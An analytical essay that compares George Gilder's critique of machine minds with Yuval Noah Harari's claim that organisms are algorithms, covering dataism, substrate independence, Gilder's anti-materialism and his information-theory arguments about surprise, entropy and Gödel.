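# George Gilder's critique of Yuval Noah Harari's dataism and "humans as algorithms"

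## Harari's claim that organisms are algorithms

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, argues in *Homo Deus* that living things are algorithms, and that computers running better algorithms may one day do most of what people now do. George Gilder, an American technology writer and co-founder of the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, names Harari in *Gaming AI* (2020) as one of those who believe a machine can be a mind, and argues that no machine can. Harari is not known to have replied to Gilder on whether human thought is a kind of computation.

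Yuval Noah Harari, who lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, claims throughout *Homo Deus* that organisms are algorithms, and he repeated the claim in later talks and interviews. The book came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. It follows *Sapiens*, his best-selling history of the human species, and continues that history into the present century.

### The argument in three steps

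Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the book, offers the argument as a reply to anyone who trusts that humans will always keep some ability that machines lack. It goes as follows:

1. Organisms are algorithms. Every animal, humans included, is a collection of organic algorithms, which natural selection has shaped over millions of years.
2. A calculation does not depend on the material of the calculator. Two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
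3. There is therefore no reason to think that organic algorithms can do anything that inorganic ones will never match or surpass.

An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that turns an input into an output or a decision. Harari uses the word in this ordinary sense, and the book illustrates it with a soup recipe and a vending machine. But he applies it unusually widely. In his talk *Homo Deus* on 27 February 2017, he extended it to feelings, which he described as biochemical calculations of probability.

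His example is a baboon on the savanna that sees a tree with bananas and a lion nearby. The baboon has to weigh the chance of starving without the bananas against the chance that the lion will eat it if it goes for them. It needs data on how many bananas there are and how ripe they are, how far away the lion is and whether it is asleep, and how hungry the baboon is and how fast it can run. Its senses collect the data, and its nervous system works out the odds in a split second. On this account, the baboon experiences the result as an emotion. If the odds favour the attempt, it feels brave, puffs up its chest and runs for the bananas; otherwise, it feels afraid and runs away. This method could evolve without a designer because baboons that habitually misjudged lions left fewer descendants.

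The abacus illustrates what philosophers call substrate independence, the claim that a computation is the same whatever material carries it out. Hardly anyone disputes this for arithmetic. If everything an animal does is computation, then silicon could contribute whatever carbon does, but the abacus has no bearing on any part of an animal's life that isn't computation.

The conclusion is also more modest than it sounds, because it sets no date and only puts the burden of proof on anyone who says computers will never match a human ability. Harari supports it with earlier predictions of this kind that failed. Experts once cited face recognition as something babies do easily and computers cannot do at all. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane listed truck driving among the jobs that machines could not take over in the foreseeable future, but ten years later Google and Tesla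 were working on automating it.

Harari applies the same reasoning to art, arguing that if art comes from organic algorithms that recognise mathematical patterns, other algorithms can learn those patterns too. His example is EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote music in the style of Bach. Steve Larson, a music professor, was sure that listeners could tell such music from real Bach, and an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Larson. According to the passages copied in Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*, a page of reading notes, the audience took EMI's piece for Bach's, Bach's for Larson's, and Larson's for the computer's. One audience's vote is weak evidence about creativity in general, but it does count against the idea that an audience can always hear the difference.

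### Intelligence without consciousness

Harari separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain or love, so his argument does not require EMI to enjoy Bach. In animals the two have always gone together. Computers have become much more intelligent but, in his view, have not become conscious at all, so he asks which of the two the world's institutions need. He answers that for armies and corporations "intelligence is mandatory but consciousness is optional", a line that Open Source Ecology reproduces.

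Harari derives the "useless class" from this claim. Its members would be unemployable as well as unemployed, and useless to the economy and the state. His reasoning relies on specialisation. A robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely difficult to build because it would have to chip spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and dress wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist works in a far narrower niche, and a machine needs to outperform them only there. Harari says most modern jobs leave 99 percent of human abilities unused, which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He also cites a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation within twenty years. He grants that new jobs will appear, but argues that they will help only if people do them better than algorithms, and that a 40-year-old cashier may not manage to become a designer of virtual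 worlds.

The political half of the idea gets less attention. In *Homo Deus* and a lecture at the Carnegie Council, Harari (2017) argued that twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, built schools and hospitals for the masses because they needed millions of soldiers and workers. Armies already need only small professional forces, drones and cyber weapons. If the civilian economy also comes to need fewer people, elites lose their reason to invest in everyone else, and people without military or economic use lose their political power.

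Harari also argues that an outside algorithm could, in theory, know a person better than that person does. He says humans are "dividuals", bundles of many algorithms without a single inner self. Those algorithms follow from genes and environment, or from chance, and never from free choice, so an outside algorithm that monitored all of them could understand the whole person. Harari told his audience that the Church and the KGB both wanted to read minds but failed because they lacked the biology and the computing power. He cites the actress Angelina Jolie, who felt healthy when a genetic test and the statistics attached to it gave her an 87 percent chance of breast cancer. She acted on the statistics and had a double mastectomy. He also imagines Google advising someone whether to marry, after reading their emails, tracking their heart rate on every date, and correcting for the excessive weight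 that an instinct from the savanna gives to good looks. Google would only have to make such decisions better than the average human, and Harari calls whether it can an empirical question.

A test for one mutation reveals a fact that a person could never learn through introspection, and doctors have long used such facts. Advice on marriage, by contrast, would require a model of the whole person, and the Jolie case is no evidence that anyone can build one.

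### Dataism

The word "data-ism" is older than Harari's book. David Brooks, a columnist at the *New York Times*, used it in February 2013 for a habit of mind he called the rising philosophy of the day, a confidence that data can correct human biases and reveal unnoticed patterns of behaviour. Harari later used the word as the name of a religion.

*Dataism Explained*, an excerpt from the last chapter of Harari's book, describes dataism as the view that the universe consists of data flows and that the worth of anything lies in what it contributes to data processing. Harari traces this view to biologists, who since Darwin have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, and to engineers, who have built ever better electronic algorithms since Alan Turing described an abstract computing machine in the 1930s. Dataism applies the same mathematics to both kinds of algorithm, and so treats *King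 Lear* and the flu virus as two patterns of data. It also reverses the usual order of learning, in which people turned data into information, information into knowledge and knowledge into wisdom. Dataists think the flow of data is now too large for human brains and would hand the work to machines.

Dataism, like other religions, has commandments. A dataist should maximise the flow of data by connecting to more and more media, and should link everything to the system, including people who would rather stay out. The resulting system may outgrow its human makers, whom Harari compares to the horses that nobody upgraded when cars replaced carriages.

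Dataism is a religion in Harari's sense because of where it places authority. For most of history people looked to God, scripture and priests for guidance. Humanism, the outlook of the last two or three centuries, moved authority to human feelings: the voter knows best, the customer is always right, beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Dataism moves it to whoever holds the data and the computing power. Harari often illustrates this shift with how people choose a book. The priest recommended the Bible, the humanist browsed a shop and trusted a gut feeling, and the Amazon customer takes a recommendation from software that records which pages readers linger over and where they stop reading.

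The algorithm thesis is a claim about what organisms are, while dataism is about what has value. A biologist could accept that a baboon's fear is a calculation and still think the baboon's suffering matters for its own sake.

### How far Harari commits himself

Harari mostly states the algorithm thesis in his own voice and cites the life sciences as his authority. He dismisses as "just wishful thinking" the hope that humans will keep some ability beyond the reach of machines, and in the February talk he said that three words, "organisms are algorithms", could sum up more than a century of biology. But he also leaves himself room to back away from the thesis. In the last chapter he calls it "current scientific dogma", an odd word choice if he simply endorses it, and says that readers should know this even if they disagree.

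Harari describes dataism without endorsing it. He attributes the harshest lines in the chapter, such as the dismissal of human experience as an outdated algorithm, to an imagined dataist. In an interview about the book, *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he said that he was not calling dataism good, and that there was a good chance the supreme authority of algorithms would turn out to be "just a myth", though one that people would still believe and live by.

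Harari does not always keep the science separate from the creed. He elsewhere presents the claim that organisms are algorithms as a result of biology, but the abstract of his September 2016 Cambridge lecture, *The Rise of Data Religion*, lists it among the beliefs of the Data Religion, alongside a cosmic duty to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and merge into it. A reviewer in Public Discourse complained of Harari's "ability to play tug of war with himself", and on this point the complaint is fair.

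Harari nonetheless states his reservations explicitly. *Homo Deus* closes with questions, the first of which is whether organisms really are just algorithms and life just data processing. He ended the February talk by warning that science is still very far from understanding the brain, and further from understanding the mind, and that organisms may turn out not to be algorithms. At the Carnegie Council, he said that he was describing possibilities, not making forecasts. Minutes later, in answer to a question, he made an exception and said he was willing to predict that AI will fundamentally change the job market this century.

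### Nexus and Davos

Harari's later work relies much less on the thesis. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, he attacks what he calls the naïve view of information, the belief that more information brings more truth and wisdom. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told the magazine *Noema* that most information is junk, and that truth is costly and takes institutions to find. This is a direct objection to the dataist's first commandment. He also proposed reading "AI" as "alien intelligence", because it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. This shifts his emphasis from 2016, when he stressed what biochemical and electronic algorithms share, but the two positions are compatible because the same mathematics can apply to different algorithms.

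At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari described AI as an agent that can learn, decide, invent and lie. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) contains no statement that organisms are algorithms. The closest he comes is to say that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people and will take over whatever consists of words, including law and scripture. To those who call AI a glorified autocomplete, he replied by asking whether anyone knows where their own next word comes from. He added that people also have nonverbal feelings, and that there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". Whether humans keep a place in the world, he suggested, may depend on how much they value those feelings and the wisdom that words cannot express. In 2017 he had described feelings as calculations that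 outside algorithms would soon perform better, whereas in 2026 he treated them as the part of human life that AI has not been shown to have.

Some of his critics think Harari's view has not changed. In *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* (2026), published in Mind Matters by the Discovery Institute's centre on artificial intelligence, a Christian theologian argues that the Davos speech still assumes humans are a kind of computer. Harari's remark about autocomplete partly supports that reading, and he is not known to have withdrawn the thesis. But the theologian also says Harari believes AI will experience books and religions as people do, which the speech contradicts. Harari has kept his distinction between intelligence and consciousness more clearly than the thesis itself. Asked in Davos whether people would still value human work, he imagined a financial adviser with no life story or emotions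 who gave better advice, and asked which adviser the audience would follow.

### Three claims to keep apart

The phrase "humans are algorithms" can stand for any of three claims, and an argument against one of them may leave the others untouched.

- **The simulation claim:** an algorithm can reproduce what an organism does.
- **The identity claim:** an organism is an algorithm, and its feelings and thoughts are steps or results in a computation.
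- **The displacement claim:** machines will outperform people at most of what society needs from them, and will push them aside.

The identity claim is the first step of Harari's argument. Together with substrate independence, it implies the simulation claim, because any algorithm can in principle run on other hardware. But the simulation claim does not imply the identity claim. A program can compute the orbit of Mars precisely, and few people would conclude that Mars is computing its orbit. The baboon example is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows that fear can usefully be described as the result of a calculation, but many things that do not calculate can be described that way. *Are We Algorithms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that a reductive metaphor has acquired the authority of science. Harari's best answer is that a nervous system, unlike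 a planet, does take in signals, combine them and act on the result. That makes the identity claim a serious hypothesis about brains, without settling whether the feeling of fear is just the processing.

The displacement claim does not depend on either of the other two. Harari's case for it rests on narrow jobs and on employers who do not care whether the work involves any conscious experience, and a machine that worked nothing like a human would satisfy those employers just as well. Proof that brains are not computers would therefore refute the identity claim without making a cashier's job any safer. Nor would machines taking over cashiers' jobs show that cashiers are algorithms.

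## What Gilder says against Harari, and the anti-materialism behind it

Gilder argues against all three claims but seldom connects them with Harari. His only known discussion of Harari by name is in the opening chapter of *Gaming AI*, a short book that the Discovery Institute published in 2020 and offers free. The chapter begins with the codebreakers of Bletchley Park, the British wartime centre where Alan Turing worked, and then turns to people who have since expected computers to surpass their makers.

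*Artificial Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, a review by Sofiia Kadykalo (2021) of Lviv Polytechnic, paraphrases the passage. She says Harari thinks that self-driving transport, social networks and "cyborgian superhumans" together form a transcendent artificial mind, which leaves people nothing to do but reach for eternal life and pleasure and become gods. She cites *Homo Deus* itself here, so the wording may not be Gilder's.

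The paraphrase combines two parts of *Homo Deus* that Harari keeps separate. He describes immortality, happiness and godlike powers as humanity's next projects, but he expects the benefits to go mainly to a small elite. His forecast for people without work is much bleaker, and he has guessed that most of them will fill their time with drugs and computer games, a remark that Mind Matters reprinted. His argument about jobs also doesn't require machines to have a mind in the full sense, because it concerns intelligence without consciousness.

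Gilder is not known to have used the word "dataism" or to have answered Harari's three-step argument directly. In interviews he prefers to argue with people he knows. When he discussed his book *Life After Google* with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution in 2018, he argued against Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger (his former tutor at Harvard) and above all Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then working at Google. Kurzweil popularised the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. Harari's name did not come up. Harari is not known to have replied to Gilder either.

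### Harari beside Kurzweil

The editors of Mind Matters, not Gilder, pair Harari with Kurzweil. In *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020), a summary of *Gaming AI*, they name the two men as examples of believers whose books predict that computers "will outstrip us by 2041". The editors give page numbers when they quote Gilder, but none for this claim. The date is also odd, because Harari sets no date in his argument, and Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

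Pairing Harari with Kurzweil is partly fair. Both men think other hardware could do the brain's work, and both expect the consequences to be enormous. But Kurzweil looks forward to people merging with their machines, whereas Harari describes that merger as a duty in a religion he doesn't share, and often warns about it.

Harari comes closest to Kurzweil on consciousness. Gilder told Robinson that Kurzweil treats consciousness as a by-product of computation, which will emerge once machines are fast enough. Public Discourse quotes Harari, who has entertained the idea that consciousness is "a kind of mental pollution" that neural networks give off and that does nothing. He considers this worth thinking about "even if it is not true". Gilder's answer to Kurzweil would also apply to this idea: "Thinking doesn't produce consciousness. Consciousness produces thinking."

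Gilder asserts this more than he argues for it, and much depends on what he means by "thinking". He grants that a calculator or a chess program beats people at certain functions, so he cannot mean solving problems. If he means conscious thought, Harari could agree that machines have not been shown to have it and still expect them to take the cashier's job.

### What others at Mind Matters say

Most of the criticism of Harari in Mind Matters comes from people other than Gilder. Jay Richards, a philosopher who wrote *The Human Advantage*, discussed Harari's *Atlantic* essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny" in a series of podcasts with Robert J. Marks, who directs the Discovery Institute's centre on artificial intelligence. Mind Matters' *Philosopher* (2019), an article about the series, reports Richards's view that AI need not subvert democracy. In the third episode, Mind Matters' *The End of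 Human Drama*, Richards and Marks spend a couple of minutes comparing Harari with Gilder's *Life After Google*.

The theologian who wrote for Mind Matters in January 2026 refers readers to Marks's book *Non-Computable You* for the case against the algorithmic view and does not cite Gilder. He takes Harari to be a functionalist, someone who holds that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain role between stimulus and response. He rejects Harari's metaphysics but concedes that if people are algorithms, Harari's predictions follow. He concedes too much, because it does not follow from people being algorithms that they will be displaced.

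In *A totalitarian future?*, the economist Arnold Kling also contrasts the two writers. He quotes Harari's view that AI will almost certainly help the powerful consolidate their power, and adds that Gilder "takes the opposite point of view" in *Life After Google*.

Kling's contrast leads to the closest Gilder comes to answering dataism. Gilder's target in that book is Google, which he accuses of believing that enough data and computing power can answer any question. He told Robinson that "the ultimate thinking element is the individual human mind", each one different, and that intelligence is spread across billions of brains, not concentrated in data centres. His remedy is the blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central owner. People would hold their own data and release only what each transaction needs.

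This is a real disagreement with Harari, who says that humans are bundles of algorithms without a single inner self. The blockchain does not settle it, though. Keeping personal data from Google would stop Google from knowing people better than they know themselves, but it would not show that an algorithm with the data could not know them that well.

### A demotion and an end-time

In the transcript in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020), Marks asked Gilder whether he saw AI as a new demotion of the human race. Gilder replied that AI "declares that the human mind is just a machine" that algorithms can simulate. He compared this to astronomy, saying that people once placed themselves at the centre of everything and that AI now reduces them to "a mere planet of a larger body". He added that believers in the singularity expect machines to outperform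 human minds at everything, at which point human beings "really will become unnecessary".

In his answer, Gilder treats the identity, simulation and displacement claims as a single position and attributes it to the AI movement. A person who accepts only one of the claims may not recognise the description.

Gilder also considers the singularity a religious idea and calls it an *eschaton*, the theological term for the final event of history. He told Robinson that Karl Marx had made the same mistake about nineteenth-century factories, thinking that industry had permanently solved the problem of producing wealth and that only its distribution remained. In Gilder's view, Google now thinks this of AI. As he describes it, machines will eclipse human minds, and Google's founders will "fly off with Elon Musk to some remote planet" while everyone else retires to the beach on a guaranteed income. In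 *Gaming AI*, he attributes the same faith to Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who imagines people and computers joined in a single global agency that Kelly calls the One Machine.

Kelly's One Machine closely resembles the all-encompassing data-processing system in Harari's last chapter. Like Gilder, Harari treats this outlook as a religion, and one that may rest on a myth. Gilder, however, is sure it is false and offers an older religion in its place.

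### The materialist superstition

Gilder, born in 1939, made his name as an opponent of sexual liberation. *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), his moral defence of capitalism, sold a million copies and became a guide to the economics of the Reagan years. Admirers often call him the living author Ronald Reagan quoted most. David Gerard, in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a hostile review of *Life After Google*, traces that claim to one passing sentence in a *New Yorker* article, which gives no evidence for it. Gilder then turned to microchips, and in *Life After Television* (1990) he foresaw a computer as portable as a watch that would recognise speech and navigate streets. In the same year he co-founded the Discovery Institute, the leading promoter of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of design. He has also been a venture capitalist and edited a technology newsletter.

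Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is made of physical things or depends wholly on them. Gilder has called it a superstition for more than thirty years. In *Microcosm* (1989), which Crisis Magazine quotes at length, he wrote that the central event of the twentieth century was "the overthrow of matter". A microchip is made of very common substances, and nearly all its value lies in its design. Joel Duff's *The Materialist Superstition* (June 1997) reproduces the closing paragraphs of a speech of the same title, which Duff understood Gilder to have given before the Pope a month earlier. The extract begins "In the beginning was the word, the idea."

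In *Gaming AI* Gilder applies the phrase to computer science. Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought a machine could act like a human brain. As evidence, Gilder quotes Shannon's remark that anyone who modelled each of the roughly ten billion nerve cells in the chess champion Bobby Fischer's head would get something that played like Fischer. But in the same remark, which Kadykalo reproduces, Shannon also said that a man is a machine "different from a computer", because it is organised differently. So Shannon made the simulation claim and held that people are machines of some kind, but he did not say that a brain is a computer.

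By 2026 Gilder had given the phrase another meaning. In *Freedom and the Future*, a review for the *Claremont Review of Books*, Gilder (2026) defines the materialist superstition as "the belief that resources are finite and running out". He was reviewing *How Progress Ends* by Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who co-wrote the 2013 estimate of jobs at risk that Harari cites. Gilder mentions neither the estimate nor Harari. He criticizes Frey for accepting gloomy assumptions about population and carbon dioxide, and for underrating how far prices have fallen when measured in hours of work.

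Gilder treats the two meanings as connected. If wealth consisted of matter, the amount of matter would limit it, but he thinks wealth consists of ideas, which have no such limit. Yet a person can reject one kind of materialism and accept the other. Many economists expect invention to overcome shortages and also assume that inventors' ideas are produced by their brains.

### From Darwin to the entrepreneur

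Gilder (2006) set out the reasoning behind the slogan in *Evolution and Me*, a *National Review* essay published that July. He says he first sensed that something was wrong with Darwinian science some forty years earlier, while working on his book *Sexual Suicide*. Economics disappointed him in the same way. Peter Klein (2006), in *George Gilder on the Evolutionary Metaphor*, highlights a passage in which Gilder complains that economists deny "intelligent design or creation even by human beings". He says they describe the entrepreneur as someone who spots opportunities or assembles available chemical elements, which leaves no room for anyone who makes something new.

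Gilder bases his main argument against Darwin on an analogy with computers. He says the content of a computation does not depend on the machine's material. Someone could know everything about the silicon and still not know what the program is doing, because the program comes from a programmer. He applies this to life. In an interview with The Jerusalem Post, he said the program in DNA is "completely independent of the DNA chemistry", because the sugar-phosphate frame that holds the genetic letters has no effect on their order. He also appealed to Francis Crick's central dogma, which holds that DNA specifies proteins and proteins cannot rewrite DNA. Gilder concludes that in nature, as in engineering, information comes before the thing that carries it.

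Gilder ranks mind above information, and information above matter. The physics forum thread *Is Intelligent Design About the Hierarchy of Information in the Universe?* contains his essay's closing thought, "Superior even to the word are the mind and the meaning".

*Knowledge and Power* (2013) applies this ranking to economics. Gilder treats capitalism as an information system and borrows Shannon's idea that information is surprise. On his account, an entrepreneur's new product creates wealth because nobody could have deduced it from what was already known. He told Robinson that "wealth is knowledge" and that growth is learning. The 2026 review likewise ends by describing growth as the discovery of surprises and "the fruits of genius". In it he also writes that no advance in physics, chemistry or biology has given "the slightest insight" into the origins of life, the processes of computation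 or the sources of consciousness. He is wrong about computation, since computers work because of the physics of semiconductors, as Gilder, who wrote *Microcosm*, knows.

### One premise and two conclusions

Harari and Gilder share the most important premise, substrate independence. It is the second step of Harari's argument and the starting point of Gilder's case against Darwin. They also agree about cells. In the Claremont review, Gilder calls the cell "a microcosmic data processor" that makes proteins at supercomputer speeds, a description that would fit in Harari's chapter on dataism.

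Harari and Gilder draw opposite conclusions from this shared premise. Harari concludes that silicon can do whatever carbon does, since the material makes no difference. Gilder argues that because the material does not determine the content, the content must come from outside it, and so from a mind. He can therefore call a cell a data processor without fearing for human dignity, because he believes a mind wrote its program. Harari attributes the program to natural selection, which requires no understanding.

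Gilder's inference has a gap because content that can exist in different materials may still need some material, and a physical process may still be able to produce it. A tune can be on vinyl or on tape, but it has to be on something. The chemistry of DNA leaves the order of the letters open, which is why DNA can store so many different messages, and Darwin's theory is about how particular orders arise. Crick's dogma does not help Gilder either, because it concerns the direction in which cells copy sequences and not how the sequences arose. Gilder told the *Boston Globe* that evolution cannot explain genetic information. *Gilder* (2005), on the biologists' blog The Panda's Thumb, made the central objection that biologists have described how evolution produces new genes with new functions.

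Gilder repeats the computer argument in *Gaming AI*, where he writes that someone who knew the location of every molecule in a computer could not work out its function without the source code. This is too strong, because engineers do recover programs from chips and memory, although they rely on a good deal of knowledge about how people build computers.

The shared premise also makes Gilder's position on AI harder to defend. If content does not depend on what carries it, he cannot object to a thinking machine because it is made of silicon. He has to deny Harari's first step, at least for people, and hold that a mind is something other than a program running in a brain. He does this by ranking mind above information, but that ranking is part of their disagreement, and Harari has no reason to accept it.

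### Critics of the anti-materialism

A reviewer in *The Independent Review* objected that Gilder's case for impossibility rests on rejecting materialism. This is a good objection to his broadest claim. Gilder agreed with Robinson that machines as intelligent as people are impossible in principle, however powerful machines become. But if materialism is true, the brain is a physical object that thinks, so the laws of nature allow such objects. Practical obstacles might still prevent anyone from building another, but Gilder would need a further argument to show that it is impossible in principle.

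Someone could still argue that the brain is wholly physical but works in a way no digital computer can copy, and so reject digital minds while remaining a materialist. Gilder sometimes seems to hold that view. Near the end of *Gaming AI*, in a line that Kadykalo quotes, he writes that "the best, most subtle analog computer remains the human brain". But an analog computer is also a machine, so it is unclear why believing that the brain is a machine should count as superstition.

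Gerard mainly accuses Gilder of creationism. He notes that Gilder thinks the biological theory of evolution is wrong, and he connects *Life After Google* with the Discovery Institute's campaign against it. Gilder is not known to have answered Gerard, but he had faced similar criticism before. He usually defends himself by saying that he argues from computers and information theory, and he told the *Globe* in 2005 that intelligent design "does not have any content". Critics at The Panda's Thumb used the remark as their headline. In *George Gilder and 'Anti-Education'* (2007), the blogger Mike the Mad Biologist doubted that Gilder's argument owed much to engineering. He quoted Gilder's statement that information "precedes its embodiment" and thought it sounded a lot like Genesis.

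Gerard's charge is relevant to AI because Gilder relies on the same principle there as he does for evolution, that new information needs a mind as its source. If natural selection can produce a working gene without a mind, the principle fails in biology, and Gilder cannot simply assume it for machines. The charge does not refute his view of AI, since he could be wrong about evolution and still be right about computers.

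Some of the sharpest criticism of Gilder comes from his own side. In *Microcosm*, he celebrates the computer for giving mankind "his promised dominion over the world". A writer in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* found this perilously close to praising man for trying to turn himself into God by technology. Gilder's chapter on Bletchley Park attributes roughly that view to Harari.

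## Does information theory show that machines cannot create?

To persuade a materialist, Gilder needs an argument that doesn't assume materialism is false, and he thinks information theory provides one. "Machines can't be minds," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018, in an interview that Econlib quotes. "Information theory shows that." Information theory is Shannon's mathematics of messages. Gilder's argument has four steps:

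1. Information is surprise. A message that contains only what the receiver already knew contains no information.
2. Machines are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A working machine therefore produces no surprises.
3. Creation is surprise. "If it wasn't surprising, we wouldn't need it," Gilder says of creativity.
4. Anything new in a machine's output must therefore come from outside the machine, and so from a mind.

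Gilder emphasizes the second step most. He told the television host Mark Levin that "if machines surprise you, they are probably breaking down", according to Mind Matters' *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"* (2018). Gerard quotes a more formal version from *Life After Google*: "Anything deterministic prohibits the very surprises that define information and reflect real creation." Gilder's account of entrepreneurs relies on the same idea of surprise.

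### What a program can do to entropy

Shannon measured the surprise of an event with probability *p* as −log₂ *p* bits. A certain event has a surprise of 0 bits, and an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit. The entropy of a source of messages is its average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. The coin's entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. Tails is more surprising with this coin than with a fair one, but it comes up too rarely to bring the average up to 1 bit.

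The probabilities depend on what the observer knows, so a card trick surprises the audience but not the magician. Shannon also left meaning out of his theory on purpose, because an engineer has to transmit a love letter and a laundry list equally well.

Mathematics supports Gilder's second step better than his remark about breakdowns. If X is a random input and f is a deterministic program, then H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), which means the output never has more entropy than the input. Suppose a program reads a number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and reports whether it is odd or even. The input has 3 bits of entropy and the output has 1. A program can lose information by giving two inputs the same output, but it can't add any, because it never gives one input two different outputs. A program with no input prints the same thing every time, so its output has no entropy.

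Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician Gilder relies on heavily, helped found a related theory that deals with single strings of symbols instead of sources. The algorithmic information in a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them, so they contain little algorithmic information. A similar bound applies here: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c, where c depends on the program f and not on x. The output can't contain much more information than the program and its input together.

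These bounds give Gilder's argument its strongest form. If people wrote the program and supplied the input, they also seem to have supplied all the information in the result. Gilder does not develop this point. In *Gaming AI* he describes creativity as "high-entropy, unexpected bits" and denies that computers have it. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complained that he goes no further.

### Noise, brains and proofs

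Entropy is a poor measure of creation because it is highest for random noise, so it would rank random text above *King Lear*. Characters drawn at random from the 26 letters and a space carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits each. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about 1 bit per letter.

The blog One Cosmos (2013) quotes Gilder's remark that a high-entropy message looks like random noise to anyone "unequipped with the proper decoding device". Entropy alone therefore can't identify creation, so the third step of his argument needs something more, such as meaning or value, which Shannon's theory doesn't measure.

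A machine can also have a random source. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different answers. Gilder dismissed this in his Hoover Institution interview, saying that "randomness is minus information" and that Google's engineers only pretend it simulates creativity. He is right about a noisy telephone line. If the line flips one bit in ten at random, the receiver loses about 0.47 bits of the message for every bit sent and gets only about 0.53. Noise is a loss there because it can corrupt a message that someone has sent. An inventor trying out variations has no finished message to corrupt, and random changes can help if a test rejects the bad ones.

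Chaitin himself used randomness this way in *Proving Darwin* (2012), which offers a mathematical model of Darwinian evolution. In the model, random mutations alter a program and a test keeps the improvements, so the program goes on improving without a designer. Gerard nevertheless calls the book intelligent-design advocacy. He searched Chaitin's work for the "mathematics of creativity" that Gilder attributes to Chaitin, and found a similar phrase only in this book.

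The bounds also apply to people. If a brain works deterministically, its output has no more entropy than its genes, upbringing and surroundings supplied. If it doesn't, it has a source of randomness, which a machine can also have. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Lawful Creativity* made the first half of this point, noting that human minds may also be wholly deterministic. Gilder needs a third possibility, a mind whose choices are neither determined nor random, which he may believe in but can't derive from Shannon's information theory.

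The bounds also don't limit machines much in practice. At one bit per letter, a novel of half a million letters contains about half a million bits, and developers train large language models on trillions of words. The inequality easily allows a novel that nobody has written before.

Mathematical proof is a harder case for Gilder. Axioms and rules of inference fix every theorem in advance. A short program could list all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that proves a given statement. By Chaitin's measure, even a very long proof found this way contains hardly more information than the statement it proves. Yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and everyone agrees that they learned something by proving it.

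Shannon's and Chaitin's measures both ignore how long a computation takes. The product of two large primes completely determines those primes, so they would not surprise a reasoner with unlimited time. In practice, they are so hard to recover that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the term "scandal of deduction" for the general puzzle that deduction adds no information and yet teaches people things. A deterministic machine can surprise people, as a proof can, because they had not worked out the consequences.

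In 1843, Ada Lovelace remarked that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. Alan Turing answered her in 1950 by recasting this as the claim that machines never take anyone by surprise, and replied that they often surprised him. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. This distinction weakens Turing's reply and also undermines Gilder's third step. A falling roof tile surprises people without creating anything, and a composer can write a new piece of the kind that listeners expected.

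A machine can also surprise people without breaking down. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked for several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth wrote "Shock! Shock!" and praised the result as an advance in "creative problem solving".

### Gödel's theorem and Turing's oracle

Gilder also appeals to logic. In *Gaming AI*, he says that believers in the singularity "defy the most crucial findings of twentieth-century mathematics and computer science" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines*, 2020). He means mainly the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel announced in 1930 and published in 1931.

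The theorem concerns formal systems, sets of axioms and rules so exact that a program could check any proof. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel built such a statement, usually called G, that in effect reads "this statement has no proof in the system". A proof of G would make G false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove G. G therefore has no proof in the system, and since that is what G states, G is true.

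Gilder told Robinson that any logical system "is necessarily dependent upon propositions that can't be proven" within it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem doesn't cover every system, since arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete. More importantly, no system depends on its own Gödel sentence, G, which is true but can't be proven within the system. A system does depend on its axioms, but mathematicians had known since Euclid that proofs have to start from assumptions. Gödel's second theorem is closer to Gilder's claim, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who trusts the system needs grounds from outside it.

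Gilder then moves from Gödel to Turing. "Turing machines are also dependent on oracles outside the machine to program them," he told Robinson. According to a summary in Investing by the Books' *Gilder, George*, *Gaming AI* also argues that every system needs an external programmer, which Turing called an oracle.

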